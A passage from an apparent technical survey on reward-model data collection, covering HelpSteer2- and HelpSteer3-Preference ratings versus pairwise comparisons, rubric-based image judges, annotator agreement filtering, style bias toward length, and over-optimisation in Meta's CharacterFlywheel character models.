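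**Ratings and comparisons together.** The best direct test of collecting both ratings and comparisons is NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). Annotators rated two responses for helpfulness and four other qualities, then chose the better one and said how much better it was. They couldn't declare a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look harder for small differences.

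The preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness ratings. When two responses had the same rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so the comparisons recorded finer differences than the ratings did. The high correlation is weaker evidence about absolute ratings, because the annotators rated each response with the other in view and chose between them immediately afterwards. All the annotators rated the responses before choosing, so the study didn't test whether that order helps.

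The researchers trained reward models on the same responses in several ways:

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, regression | 93.0 |
| Preferences, ordinary Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Preferences, Llama 2's margin | 91.5 |
| Preferences, stronger ones weighted more | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted preferences | 93.7 |

Models trained on ratings and models trained on comparisons scored about equally well on RewardBench once the loss used the strength of each preference. Combining the two kinds of data raised the better score by 0.7 points, but chance could explain a gain that small on 2,985 test pairs. NVIDIA later stopped relying on RewardBench, partly because its correct math answers are formatted differently from its wrong ones.

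The practical case for having both models is stronger. The model trained on ratings usually gave scores between 0 and 4, each with a fixed meaning, while the final model trained on preferences gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7. Wang and colleagues recommend the ratings model for discarding poor training examples and the preference model for RLHF.

**Rubrics.** In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge generated images one at a time. It writes a list of criteria for the particular image, answers yes or no for each, and then gives a score. When the researchers refined the model with a reward like Bradley–Terry's, its scores drifted toward the two ends of the scale, because widening the gap between two images' scores always raised the reward, even when the images were already in the right order. They fixed this by giving no extra reward once the gap reached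 a set size. Chatbot developers who use pairwise comparisons to refine rubric scores could have the same problem.

A majority vote among several judges reduces independent errors but not biases the judges share. If each judge errs independently on 20% of pairs, a majority of three errs on about 10%, but if all three favour long responses, the majority will too. Giving the same judge a pair twice shows how much of the error is random. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people made the same choice 68% of the time when a pair was repeated. We would expect this rate if they had fixed preferences and reported the wrong one 20% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

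For HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA asked three to five people about each pair, so disagreement could reflect either carelessness or real differences of opinion. NVIDIA kept the three most similar answers to each pair and dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, rose from 0.49 to 0.84, and to 0.88 after pairs with no overall preference were also removed. Much of that rise is automatic because the filter removes disagreement. The filter probably removes some of the harmful errors on close pairs, but also minority opinions and examples of small improvements.

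### What developers disclose

Careful collection has not eliminated style bias. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's next dataset, which contains more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 annotators, including specialists for science, code and languages other than English. The reward model trained on the English data preferred a short correct response to a wrong one 85% of the time when the wrong one was also short, but only 60% of the time when it was longer. For a reward model trained on the multilingual data, the rate fell less, from 85% to 78%.

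Both datasets used the same question and filtering, so the difference must have come from the prompts, the responses or the annotators. The annotators worked for different companies, and those who labeled the English data also tended to report stronger preferences. Wang and colleagues suggest that one company may have trained its annotators to give firmer answers, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Strength labels may therefore need the same correction for severity as ratings do.

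RLHF with the English reward model nevertheless raised Llama 3.3 70B's Arena-Hard score more, from 62.4 to 87.0, compared with 69.8 for the multilingual one. An LLM judge assigns those scores and may likewise favor longer responses. But the English model was also better at identifying correct answers on JudgeBench, so style probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of Meta's model for the AI characters that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators compared responses by how engaging they were. The developers filtered the pairs by differences in length and number of emojis, and tracked which stylistic habits were more common in preferred responses. Filtering by length prevents the reward model from learning that longer is better, but leaves few examples from which it could learn that extra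 length is worthless.

Meta trained two reward models on these comparisons. One scores a single response and guides reinforcement learning. The other reads two responses together and picks the better one. The developers use both to evaluate new versions, partly to catch improvements that appear only in the scores of the model that guided training.

Version 12 is an example of optimisation going too far. The reward model scored version 12's responses higher than the previous version's on 70.7% of user prompts, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testers. In a week-long experiment with real users, one measure of engagement hardly changed and another fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now try to keep the reward model's win rate for a new version below 65%, and ideally around 60%. They based that limit on a handful of releases, so it may not suit other products.

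Users of the product see one response at a time, so their reactions avoid the distortions of side-by-side viewing. Meta trained models to predict five such reactions, including whether a user continues the conversation within ten minutes. The data were noisy even after heavy filtering, and Meta used only two of the reactions, continuing and giving a thumbs up, to select training examples. It kept annotators' comparisons as the main reward and calls the use of user reactions in reinforcement learning an open research question.
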